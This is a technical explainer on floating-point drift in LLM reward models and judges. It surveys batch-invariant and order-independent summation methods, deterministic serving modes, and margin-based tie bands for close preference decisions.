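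LMSYS changed how SGLang processes long prompts for the same reason. Suppose two texts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, and the server can process 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally it would process the whole first text and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, this cuts the second text 144 tokens into its second piece, and the position of the cut depends on the length of the first text. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops after the second text's first full piece and leaves the rest for the next round. LMSYS tested this by taking prompts of several lengths from one long text and batching them at random over 50 trials. Qwen3-8B produced as many as 18 different outputs at one prompt length in normal mode, but only one at each length in deterministic mode.

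There are other solutions besides fixed pieces. SGLang's version of FlashAttention-3, a popular attention kernel, does not split the sum. DeepSeek wrote one kernel that keeps a whole text on a single core and another that shares it among several cores. The second kernel adds in the same order as the first.

### Models that run on several GPUs

Thinking Machines Lab's article doesn't cover additions between GPUs, but large models often need several GPUs. Some ways of dividing the work are harmless. If every GPU holds the full model and scores its own share of the responses, adding GPUs changes only the batch size. If each GPU holds different layers, it only passes its results to the next GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports identical bits when one, two or four GPUs shared a model's layers this way.

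Tensor parallelism, the usual arrangement within one machine, divides the weight matrices inside each layer among GPUs. Zhang and colleagues explain why batch-invariant kernels are not enough here. Each GPU can compute its own outputs in full for some matrices, but for others it has only part of every sum, and the GPUs must add their partial totals. The order of addition then depends on the number of GPUs. If the totals of four tiles are 256, 1, 1 and 1, as in the earlier BF16 example, one GPU adding from left to right gets 256 and two GPUs get 258.

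Zhang and colleagues presented a remedy, Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The kernels add totals in pairs. With four totals, they add the first to the second and the third to the fourth, then add the two results. A single GPU does all three additions. Two GPUs each do one of the first two additions, then combine their results. Four GPUs start with one total each and exchange numbers at both stages. In the example, the calculation is (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) in all three cases, which gives 258. The GPUs therefore agree, but the correctly rounded sum is 260.

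Inside one GPU, the method resembles carrying in binary addition. The kernel keeps a total until a second one at the same level is ready, adds the two, and moves the result up a level. Zhang and colleagues prove that the order of additions stays the same by repeatedly cutting the tree in half. The two halves can be on different GPUs, and only the final addition joins them. The proof requires the number of GPUs to be a power of two and each GPU to have the same number of tiles. If the number of tiles is not a power of two, the kernel can first add them in equal groups, for example 24 tiles in eight groups of three.

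To test the kernels, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They kept the random seed fixed and used 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels produced 12 different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels produced 7.87 on average, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced this to one.

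The figure of 7.87 is close to the maximum of 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 different outputs. The batch size made no difference with one GPU or with two, though the two set-ups disagreed with each other. With four or eight GPUs, the output still varied with the batch size, giving up to three outputs each. Two GPUs avoid this variation because adding two numbers gives the same result in either order, whereas three or more totals can be grouped in different ways, which can change the rounded sum.

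### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In most other operations, a tiny change in the input causes a small change in the output, but a tiny change in the router's scores can change which experts it selects. If the last place is between two experts with scores of 0.412 and 0.411, a drift of 0.002 can swap them, and an expert with different weights then processes the token. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes numerical mismatch much more severe than in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

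Routing could therefore amplify a rounding error even in a reward model. The error can change which experts process the input text, even though it can't change the text itself.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ordinary language models, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Llama-3.1-70B, on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at three levels of server load. Under SGLang's standard settings, the load changed the final answer to 33 problems for the mixture-of-experts model and 16 for the dense one. This fits the argument about routing, but the models also differ in size and training, so routing may not be the reason. With SGLang's deterministic mode on, neither model's text changed.

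Batch-invariant arithmetic needs no special rule for the router, because the router selects the same experts whenever it receives the same bits. The experts' matrix multiplications do need special handling, because servers normally choose these kernels' settings based on the number of tokens in the batch.

### The deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

SGLang and vLLM, another open-source program for serving language models, both provide modes that use batch-invariant kernels. Developers can turn on either mode with a single setting instead of writing the kernels themselves.

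The modes also restrict the choice of kernel. Two kernels can each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently, so a server that switches between them by batch size brings the drift back. Xin and colleagues found that the only way to tell which kernels agree is to measure them. In one attention kernel, two tile widths gave different results for 31 of 32 token log-probabilities. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 settings for the experts gave the same bits, so switching among them cannot have caused drift in that model. SGLang's and vLLM's modes avoid the problem by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent, which Xin and colleagues built, keeps faster kernels and, before the server starts, fixes the values used to choose among them.

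When LMSYS announced SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025, it worked only for dense models and on one or two GPUs. SGLang's manual page, *Deterministic Inference*, now includes a mixture-of-experts example. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels its mode as beta. vLLM's mode at first required an Nvidia GPU of the H100 generation or newer, but it now also supports the older A100 generation and some AMD and Intel hardware. With tensor parallelism, it adds the GPUs' totals in a fixed order, except that vLLM may still switch methods as the batch grows if a total's size is not a multiple of 16 bytes. This affects none of the models that the developers have validated.

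Xin and colleagues tested both modes on four GPUs by varying the other requests in the batch, the request's position in it and how much of its prompt was already stored. Both modes passed every test, producing log-probabilities that matched bit for bit. Under standard settings, SGLang failed 9 of 26 tests with Llama-3.1-70B.

*Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested the first version of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on several small models, and none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model for which vLLM's developers had reported success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a later test that failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPUs with the mode on but passed on other hardware. These results are a reason to test the exact combination of model and GPU before relying on either mode.

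*LLM-42* (2026) also objects that one user who asks for deterministic output forces every request in the same batch through slower kernels. This matters for a public chatbot but hardly for a reward model, because a developer who wants one score to be reproducible probably wants all of them to be.

### What a reward model needs

A reward model should be easier to make batch-invariant than a judge that writes out its reasons. It reads a finished response in one pass, so it needs no random seeds. It also avoids the hardest case for attention, where the server processes one new token against a long stored text. The reward model can process all the tokens of a response together, which usually gives the GPU enough work without splitting any sums.

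Even with ordinary kernels, the batch may not matter for long responses. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that, when language models only read text, the effect of batch size disappeared above about 4,000 tokens, where the library used the same kernels for every batch size. The threshold depends on the model and the software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no effect at 512 tokens with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most chatbot responses are much shorter than 4,000 tokens, so a developer can't rely on length to remove the drift.

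Another option is to score every response alone. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues that gets reproducible results mostly from ordinary kernels, reads prompts this way. A response scored alone always has the same shape, so the library chooses the same kernels each time. When CoRun generates text, it instead pads every batch to one fixed size. That works only if a text's row in the batch doesn't affect its result, which is true of most kernels but not all. A reward model can skip the generation stage. But the developer loses the speed that Pulipaka and colleagues gained by batching responses of similar length.

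Prompt caching can bring the problem back. In GRPO, the reward model scores several responses to the same prompt, and a server can save time by processing the prompt once and storing the result. A response may then go through the model with or without its prompt, which changes the shape of the computation. A developer who scores responses one at a time with ordinary kernels should turn this caching off or make sure every response uses it in the same way.

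SGLang can serve reward models, but its built-in check counts distinct generated texts, which a reward model doesn't produce. vLLM's developers list the models they have validated, and none is described as a reward model. A suitable test would score the same responses alone, in batches of several sizes, in different rows of the batch, and beside short and long texts. It should compare the raw scores bit for bit, because two runs can produce the same preference labels from different scores.

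### Where the guarantee ends

vLLM's *Reproducibility* limits the guarantee to the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Zhao and colleagues set similar limits for CoRun, and also exclude changes to the number format or to the number of GPUs in tensor parallelism. The table shows which changes leave the bits the same.

| What changes | Batch-invariant kernels | With tree-based kernels added |
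|---|---|---|
| Batch size or neighbouring texts | Same | Same |
| Number of GPUs dividing each layer | May differ | Same, for powers of two |
| Type of GPU | May differ | May differ |
| Software version | May differ | May differ |
| Number format | May differ | May differ |

The type of GPU can affect the result because the chip determines part of the order in which numbers are added. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a tensor core in Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total in one step, and a single instruction performs two such steps. Other generations can group the products differently, and software cannot change the grouping inside an instruction. Separate cards of the same type give identical results, as A100s from two cloud providers did.

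The effects of software updates are less predictable. The same paper found that moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, left the A100's results unchanged, but major library updates shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. Batch-invariant kernels also can't help if the whole batch shares one scaling factor. Xin and colleagues warn that 8-bit floating-point numbers can have this problem, as did the 8-bit integers that Kasa and colleagues tested.

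An auditor can sometimes check a result without the original GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* presents a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs on a CPU, including their rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes RepDL, a library that instead aims to produce the same bits on different machines from the start.

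With the standard modes, a developer who moves a reward model from A100s to H100s should expect some scores to change. If one response in a pair already has a score from the old machines, it is safer to score both on the new ones than to compare an old score with a new one. Storing the GPU type, the number of GPUs, the software versions and the number format with each score lets the developer tell later which scores are comparable.

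## Sums that do not depend on order: methods from scientific computing

Batch-invariant and tree-based kernels produce identical bits by always adding in the same order. Other methods change the addition itself so that every order gives the same total. A program can then split a sum among any number of cores or GPUs, and regroup it when the load changes, without affecting the result. Scientists who run large simulations developed several of these methods before the problem came up in language models.

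### Nine paths in ten runs

In physics, lattice QCD simulates the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, on a grid of points in space and time. The simulations solve very large systems of equations. They start from a guess and improve it over thousands of steps, using sums over the whole grid to compute each correction.

Clark (2023), in *Restoring Reproducibility to Lattice QCD*, ran one such solver ten times on the same problem, changing only the number of GPU threads that shared the sums. The ten runs took nine different paths. Using numbers with about 107 significant bits, twice the usual precision, reduced the number of paths to six. With an order-independent method of adding, all ten runs took the same path.

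The runs all aimed for the same small remaining error, but Clark points out that the solver's measure of error is insensitive to some kinds of mistake, so two solutions that look equally good by that measure can be wrong in very different ways. The simulation builds on these solutions, and a tiny difference between them can change its course. A complete description of such a simulation would have to specify the order of every addition. Extra precision did not solve the problem here, just as FP32 does not eliminate drift in a reward model.

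Ocean and climate models are just as sensitive to the order of summation. *An order-invariant real-to-integer conversion sum* (Hallberg and Adcroft, 2014) describes a second use for exact totals, which is to check that an ocean model does not lose water or salt. Rounding in the global total can hide a small loss. Comparing exact totals from one step to the next made the check up to a thousand times more precise, which helps to find subtle bugs.

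Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, note that some tests of the quantum chemistry program CP2K allow a difference of only 10⁻¹⁴. In their trials, shuffling a list of 100,000 random numbers changed its sum by as much as 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. A correct program could therefore fail such a test because it added numbers in a different order. They also checked the common assumption that these differences follow a normal distribution. It held for one way of adding on a GPU but failed for another, in which every thread added its number to one shared total. It is therefore worth checking the distribution of drift before treating it as noise and putting a standard error on it.

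### The superaccumulator

The numbers 256, 1, 0.375 and −256 are enough to compare the main methods. Their exact sum is 1.375, which BF16 can store, but ordinary BF16 addition can give 0, 0.375, 1, 1.375 or 2, depending on the order. Adding from left to right gives 0, because 256 + 1 and 256 + 0.375 both round to 256. Adding 1 and 0.375 first gives 1.375. Adding 256 to that gives 257.375, which rounds to 258, and subtracting 256 leaves 2.

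A superaccumulator avoids this by never rounding during the sum. It is a very wide fixed-point number with a place for every bit that any input could contain. The idea goes back at least to Kulisch and Miranker (1984), and *Fast Exact Summation Using Small and Large Superaccumulators* (Neal, 2015) describes a fast version. The table shows the principle with four columns, each worth 16 times the one to its right.

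| Number | 256s | 16s | 1s | 16ths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| −256 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The total is 1 + 6/16, or 1.375. Every entry is a whole number, so the sum is the same in any order. The program rounds only once, when it converts the finished total back to an ordinary floating-point number.

Neal's version adds 64-bit floating-point numbers using 67 columns, each worth 2³² times the one below. To add a number, the program reads its exponent to find which column to use and how far to shift the fraction bits. Bits that don't fit go into the next column up, so each addition changes at most two columns. Each column is a 64-bit integer that overlaps the next by 32 bits, which leaves room for 2,047 additions before the program has to carry between columns.

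This method returns the exact sum, correctly rounded, which is the strongest guarantee of any method here. But each sum takes a lot of memory. A matrix multiplication computes thousands of sums at once, and a GPU has little fast memory to hold them.

The number of bits needed for an exact sum depends on the number format. FP16 has such a narrow range that 40 bits can represent any FP16 number in fixed point, as Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*. A 64-bit integer could therefore hold the exact sum of about eight million of them. BF16 has the much wider range of FP32 and would need about 260 bits. A matrix multiplication adds products, which need roughly twice as many bits.

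### Binned summation

Ahrens and colleagues save space by keeping only the most significant columns. They divide the range of exponents into fixed bins and cut each number into slices, one per bin. The program adds the slices in each bin exactly and discards the lowest bins, which computes, in their words, "a well-defined approximation of the sum exactly".

Suppose the columns in the table are the bins, and the program keeps three. The largest number is 256, so it keeps the 256s, 16s and 1s. In the 1s bin, 0.375 rounds to 0, so the program discards all of it. The total is 1, which is 0.375 too low, but it is the same in every order.

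This works even if the largest number comes last. If the program reads 0.375 first, it starts with the 16ths bin and the two bins below it, and puts 6 in the 16ths. When it reads 1, it adds the 1s bin and drops the lowest bin. When it reads 256, it switches to the 256s, 16s and 1s bins, which discards the 6. The bins that remain at the end depend only on the largest number in the list, which is the same in every order. The program therefore needs only one pass through the numbers. Several processors can also bin separate shares of the numbers and then combine their bins in any order.

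The error has a known limit:

error ≲ n × max|x| × 2^(−W(K−1)) + 7ε × |exact sum|

Here n is the number of inputs, max|x| is the largest absolute value among them, W is the width of a bin in bits, and K is the number of bins. The second term comes from converting the bins back to one number, and ε is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit floating point. In the example, W is 4 and K is 3, so the first term is 4 × 256 × 2⁻⁸ = 4. The actual error is 0.375, well below that.

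The real settings are far more accurate. For 64-bit numbers, Ahrens and colleagues recommend three bins of 40 bits, so the power of two in the first term of the error limit is 2⁻⁸⁰. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, this limit can be hundreds of millions of times smaller than the limit for ordinary addition. Storing the bins takes six floating-point numbers, two for each bin.

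Each bin is an ordinary floating-point number, and the method leaves some of its bits free so that additions to it don't round. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits, including the implicit leading 1, and the bins for FP32 are 13 bits wide. The other 11 bits leave room to add about 2,000 slices exactly. A second number for each bin records the overflow, which raises the limit to more than eight billion slices.

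### Integers at a common scale

Binned summation makes floating-point numbers behave like integers, and Clark asks why programmers don't just use integers. The program would express every number as a whole number of some small unit, add the integers and convert the total back.

With a unit of one quarter, the example becomes 1,024, 4, 1 and −1,024. The third integer is 1 because 0.375 is one and a half quarters and the program drops the half. The total is 5 quarters, or 1.25, in every order. With a unit of one eighth, the integers are 2,048, 8, 3 and −2,048, which add up to 11 eighths, or exactly 1.375.

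A finer unit loses less to rounding, but it makes the integers larger, so they can overflow. A signed 16-bit integer goes up to 32,767. That is enough to hold the sum of 15 numbers as large as 256 if the unit is 1/8, but not even one such number if the unit is 1/256. So the program has to know roughly how large the numbers are, and how many there are, before it starts.

One solution is to look at all the numbers first. MOAB's *IntegerReprosum.cpp*, a file adapted from the climate model E3SM, finds the largest and smallest exponents across all processors, calculates a common scale, then converts and adds the numbers.

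Hallberg and Adcroft avoid that search by representing each number as several integers with fixed scales. They suggest six 64-bit integers, each worth 2⁴⁶ times the one before. This covers magnitudes from about 10⁻⁴² to 10⁴¹ and allows 131,071 additions before the program must carry. The method gives exactly 1.375 for the example, since it is in effect a small superaccumulator, and it loses information only if a number has bits below the lowest integer. The same total can have several representations, because 1 in one integer equals 2⁴⁶ in the integer below. These could round differently at the end, so the program must first convert the total to a standard form.

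The ocean model MOM6 uses this method for its global sums. According to *MOM6 Self Consistency*, the model's solutions are identical for every number and arrangement of processors, so a mismatch proves that the code is wrong.

| Method | Result for the example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 addition | 0, 0.375, 1, 1.375 or 2 | Depends on the order |
| Superaccumulator | 1.375 | Exact sum, rounded once |
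| Binned summation, three bins | 1 | Same in every order, with a known error limit |
| Integers, in quarters | 1.25 | Same in every order, with an error below one unit per number, if nothing overflows |

### Determinism levels in Nvidia's library

Standard GPU software now includes binned summation. Nvidia's *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (2026) describes version 3.1 of the CUDA Core Compute Libraries, a collection of basic GPU routines. This version lets programmers choose among three levels of determinism when they sum an array.

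The lowest level, "not_guaranteed", uses atomic additions, so the total can change between runs. The default, "run_to_run", adds in a fixed tree and gives the same bits whenever the input, the launch settings and the GPU are the same. According to the documentation page *cub::DeviceReduce*, another generation of GPU may give a different total because the library can divide the array into tiles of a different size. The highest and slowest level, "gpu_to_gpu", uses binned summation with three bins and gives the same total on every GPU.

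The highest level would suit a developer who averages the reward scores of 1,000 responses and wants the same mean on any machine. Since the result doesn't depend on order, shuffling the responses shouldn't change the mean either. But the scores themselves can still vary, because they come from matrix multiplications inside the reward model, and the three levels so far apply only to reductions, which combine an array into one number.

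### Why tensor cores need more than a reproducible sum

In principle, a matrix multiplication could use any of these methods. Ahrens and colleagues describe how a program would compute each product separately and add it to a reproducible accumulator. A program can't do this on a tensor core, which adds the products within a single instruction and returns only the result.

*Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs how the tensor cores in Nvidia's Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, multiply FP16 numbers. The cores compute the products with extra precision and add them in groups, shifting them to a common exponent and cutting off the bits that no longer fit. They then round the total to the output format.

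Suppose the four numbers in the example are products inside one such instruction. A circuit that cuts off everything below a quarter returns 1.25, while one that keeps one more bit returns 1.375. Real tensor cores keep many more bits, but the problem is the same. A superaccumulator could add thousands of these results without error, and the final scores would still differ because the inputs to the sum already differed.

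Such differences occur between generations of GPU. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, wrote a formal model of three generations and used it to generate inputs that produce different results on different generations. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of the V100, A100, H100 and B200, and refined them until they matched the chips bit for bit on large sets of random inputs. These models allow a developer to reproduce an old result in software, but don't remove the differences between chips.

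Even on a single GPU, summing partial totals reproducibly doesn't guarantee the same result if the kernel can move the boundaries between the parts. If one core adds 256 and 1 in BF16, it gets 256, so the 1 is lost before the reproducible sum begins. If a boundary separates the two numbers, both reach that sum. To keep the partial totals the same every time, the kernel must fix a smallest piece of work that it never divides.

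### How UniMatch avoids adding partial sums

*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) presents UniMatch, which applies this idea to whole language models. It is designed for reinforcement learning, where the sampler and the trainer should give each token the same probability but usually divide the model among GPUs differently. UniMatch removes the additions whose result depends on how the model is divided, so each program can keep the arrangement that suits it best. Making both programs add in the same order would prevent this.

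Where possible, UniMatch divides the work so that no sum is split between GPUs. Suppose a layer has to compute many outputs, each of the form a + b + c + d. With ordinary tensor parallelism, one GPU may have a and b and another c and d, so they have to add their partial totals. In UniMatch, each GPU computes some of the outputs in full, and the system puts the finished outputs side by side, so the number of GPUs no longer affects any sum. Each GPU needs all the inputs, which requires more communication, so UniMatch sends finished tiles to the other GPUs while it computes the next ones.

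Attention is harder to divide this way because it has too few independent outputs for the number of GPUs and cores. For each token, it computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, giving a token with score x the weight e^(x − c). The offset c keeps the weights in a manageable range and cancels out of the average. Ordinary kernels use the highest score in each piece as that piece's offset, so they must rescale their totals when they combine the pieces. UniMatch cuts the text into blocks of 128 tokens at fixed positions, computes each block in floating point, then converts the block's totals to 64-bit integers and adds those.

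For this to work, every GPU must use the same offset before any of them has seen all the scores. Zhu and colleagues first tried an upper limit they could calculate in advance, but it was so far above the real scores that 63 per cent of the results rounded to zero. They then chose the highest score in the block that contains the current token. This is usually close to the overall maximum, and in a simulation it gave almost exactly the same accuracy as the overall maximum. If a score elsewhere is much higher, UniMatch adds that block's weights at a coarser scale and combines the scales at the end. Fewer than one row in 200 needed this.

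In mixture-of-experts models, UniMatch treats each expert's output as the smallest piece and adds the outputs as 32-bit integers. It calculates the scale before the experts run, from the size of the token's numbers, the router's weights and a constant for each expert. The scale has to allow for the largest possible output, so in about one case in 10,000, even the largest output may keep fewer than eight significant bits, the precision of BF16.

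Zhu and colleagues tested UniMatch with different numbers of GPUs and different ways of splitting the text in the kernels, and all 3,844 pairs of attention configurations they compared matched bit for bit. When they removed any one of its mechanisms, none of 2,964 pairs matched. The sampler and trainer also agreed on all 16.6 billion response tokens in a 300-step training run. Integer addition did not reduce accuracy in attention. UniMatch correctly rounded 95.7 per cent of the outputs, compared with 50.8 per cent for an ordinary method that divided the text among eight GPUs.

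These tests used the token probabilities of ordinary language models. A reward model contains the same kinds of layers, so the method should work for one too, with one GPU computing the last layer's single output in full. The guarantee requires GPUs that give the same bits for each instruction, so it doesn't extend from an A100 to an H100. UniMatch also relies on batch-invariant kernels for smaller operations such as RMSNorm.

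### When climate modellers accept different bits

Climate models that use reproducible sums can still give different answers with a new compiler, library or supercomputer, because these can change other parts of the arithmetic. MOM6's developers require bit-reproducible expressions in the code but allow answers to differ between processor types, compilers and mathematical libraries (Ward, Hallberg and Adcroft, 2023, *The MOM6 Development Cycle*).

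Someone then has to decide whether a difference is harmless. For the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a climate model with over 2.5 million lines of code, scientists used to run the old and new versions for about 400 simulated years and compare the climates by hand. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015) introduced a statistical test to replace this process. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the test.

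1. Developers run the accepted version many times, changing the initial temperatures by about one part in 10¹⁴ each time. They stop after nine time steps, or four and a half simulated hours.
2. They average each output, such as rainfall, over the whole globe.
3. They use principal component analysis to turn the averages into a smaller set of uncorrelated combinations, and record how much each one varies between runs. This can expose an unusual relationship, such as heavy rain without clouds, even if each value is normal by itself.
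4. They run the new version three times and calculate the same combinations.
5. The new version fails if at least three combinations fall outside the accepted range in two or more of the three runs. Developers set the width of that range to limit how often the accepted version would fail its own test.

*Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports that developers used the test to check CESM's move from the Yellowstone supercomputer to its successor, Cheyenne. The approach has spread to other software. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) used a simpler version to check a climate model that an AI agent had translated into another programming language. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) compared a GPU version of CESM's land model with the original over five simulated years, and used runs with tiny initial changes to measure how much rounding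 alone could make the results differ.

The test shows only whether the two versions differ by more than the accepted version's own variation, not which one is correct. It can also miss changes that don't affect the averages. Price-Broncucia and colleagues cite an ocean model in which averaging over the globe hid the effects of real configuration changes.

A developer could use the same approach when moving a reward model from A100s to H100s. They would score a fixed set of responses on the old GPUs in many batch shapes, record how much each score varies, and check whether the new GPUs' scores fall within that range. The batch shapes would have to produce different rounding errors, or the range would be too narrow and a harmless move would fail the check. The developer should also compare the scores and margins of individual responses, because averages can hide flipped preference labels, as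 they hid changed verdicts in Xie and Alanwar's tests.

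## The view that only close decisions need protection

Drift can reverse a preference label, or a judge's choice between two answer tokens, only when the two scores are close. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the fast kernels for most of the work and using extra computation only for close decisions.

Measurements on ordinary language models support the premise. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, put 500 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under several number formats, batch sizes and serving programs, and compared the top-scoring first token of each answer with the FP32 result. On 39 of the questions, the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.25 apart. In the five FP16 and BF16 set-ups, the top token changed on 8 to 23 per cent of these questions and on none of the other 461. The overall agreement rate, which stayed above 98 per cent, does not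 show this concentration. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found the same pattern in a smaller model, where all 62 flips in 32,640 FP16 steps came from the 4.3 per cent of steps with a margin below 0.05.

### A margin above 2q cannot flip

Suppose a change of batch can move any score by at most q, and response A leads response B. In the worst case, A's score falls by q while B's rises by q, which cuts the lead by 2q. A therefore stays ahead whenever

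r(A) − r(B) > 2q

Pulipaka and colleagues saw a drift of at most 0.0016 in their reward models. If no score can move further than that, every pair with scores more than 0.0032 apart keeps its label. For a BF16 reward model whose scores move by one step of 0.03125, the threshold is 0.0625.

The rule is cautious, because drift that moves both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin. Wu and Xu prove a tighter version for token scores, in which the top token cannot change if its margin exceeds the range of the errors (the highest minus the lowest). If the errors run from −0.01 to +0.03, the range is 0.04, whereas 2q is 0.06.

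A developer can measure q on a sample of typical responses by adapting the procedure that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use for token scores.

1. Score every response alone.
2. Score every response alone again, to rule out causes other than batching.
3. Score the same responses in batches and record how far each score moves.
4. Take the largest movement as q, or a high percentile if a few exceptions are acceptable.

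Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty set q at the 99.9th percentile, which was 0.375 for Qwen2.5-0.5B in BF16. They record the change in the margin itself, so a margin above q would be enough, and their threshold of 2q is stricter than necessary.

The eight step properties tested, including the batch size, the position in the text and the model's uncertainty, each changed the typical drift by less than 30 per cent. It therefore seems reasonable to use one q for all steps with the same model, number format and hardware. The hardware matters because the largest drift can differ even when the typical drift does not. On two Nvidia GPUs, the typical FP16 drift was almost identical, but the largest was 0.086 on one and 0.133 on the other.

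### A band of ties

The rule adds a third preference label, "too close to call", for pairs whose margin is below 2q. If the margin is above 2q, the higher score wins.

Statisticians have long used similar bands for human judges. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, in which a judge who cannot perceive a small difference declares a tie. It adds a threshold α to the Bradley–Terry formula:

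P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − α))

The formula for the probability that B beats A is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When α = 0, ties have zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The simplest way to handle a tied pair is to drop it. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before one stage of training. This wastes data, some of it expensive, but the loss is small because rounding requires dropping only pairs within a narrow band of margins. A margin of 0.0625 means a 51.6 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, so the label is nearly a coin toss. Still, dropping a tied pair loses the information that the two responses are about equally good.

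Chen and colleagues tested whether training can use this information. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a translation task, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, gave worse results than training on the clear pairs alone. A version of DPO based on the Rao–Kupper formula could use the same pairs, labelled as ties, without making the results worse.

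In these experiments α was about 1.1, chosen so that two equally good responses would tie half the time. That is almost 18 times the 0.0625 band for one BF16 step. A developer who already drops pairs whose scores are too close to show a clear preference will usually have removed the ones that rounding could flip.

With a tie band, no label can reverse from A to B, but a label can still change between a win and a tie. Suppose q = 0.03, so the threshold is 0.06. If A scores 5.10 and B scores 5.03 in one batch, the margin is 0.07 and A wins. If they score 5.08 and 5.04 in another batch, the margin is 0.04 and the pair is a tie. If margins are spread evenly around zero, roughly twice as many pairs will change category this way as would have flipped without the band, because the band has two edges.

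### Recomputing the close calls

Rescoring the close pairs with reproducible arithmetic solves the problem at the edges. For a reward model, this can be as simple as scoring each response alone, as in the first step of the measurement. In the example, A wins outright in the first batch, but in the second the pair is close enough to be rescored. If a fast score never differs from the reproducible one by more than 0.03, rescoring can change A's lead by at most 0.06. A led by 0.07 in the first batch, so the rescoring must also favour A, and every batch leads to the same label.

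Wu and Xu suggest writing such rules into a "kernel contract", which states how far a fast kernel may depart from a reference kernel on each kind of input and what the server should do when it departs further. One of their examples is to send low-margin prompts to an FP16 kernel. That would reduce flips but not eliminate them, since FP16 still changed the top token on 3 of their 39 close questions.

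A judge that writes out its reasons is harder to protect because it makes a decision at every token. *LLM-42*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, describes a system that lets the server generate text quickly and then checks it.

1. The server reads the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other requests, so the first token of the answer is reproducible.
2. It generates the next few tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
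3. The same model then processes those tokens again in a single pass. This pass always has the same shape, with dummy tokens to fill any gap, so the kernels always add in the same order.
4. The server keeps the fast tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that point, and discards the rest.
5. It also replaces the entries that attention stored during the fast pass with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, small errors in them could affect later tokens even when every token so far has matched.

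Suppose a judge's first token is "The" and the fast pass continues with "second response is". If the checking pass also produces "second" but then produces "answer" instead of "response", the server keeps "The second answer", discards "is" and continues from there. If all three tokens match, the server also accepts the next token, which the checking pass has already computed. Each check therefore adds at least one token.

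Checking more tokens at a time uses the GPU more efficiently, but a mismatch then discards more work. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the server recomputed 6.8 per cent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46 per cent when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. Users can turn checking on for individual requests, so a developer can use it for an evaluation and leave it off for creative writing.

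LLM-42 checks every token of a protected request, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of q. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ask how many of those checks are necessary. Across five ordinary language models and three sets of problems, batching flipped between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of tokens, counting only the steps before the texts diverged. Their system accepts the token from the fast pass if the margin between the top two tokens is above a threshold. Otherwise, a deterministic pass recomputes the step and, if the result differs, replaces the token and its stored entries.

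On Llama-3.1-8B, MarginGate checked 18.56 per cent of steps and reproduced every text in the tests exactly. About 0.5 per cent of steps on the same problems flip, so it made nearly forty checks for each flip. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, needed checks on 49.5 per cent of steps because near-ties are more common in its output. A judge that reasons at length may need checks at a rate closer to this one.

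MarginGate leaves the stored entries of unchecked steps unchanged. Chu and colleagues justify this by showing that errors in these entries stay steady until the first flip, then jump. The text is therefore the same in every batch, but the scores behind it can still vary. A developer who reads a judge's verdict from the scores of two answer tokens would still need a tie band when comparing them.

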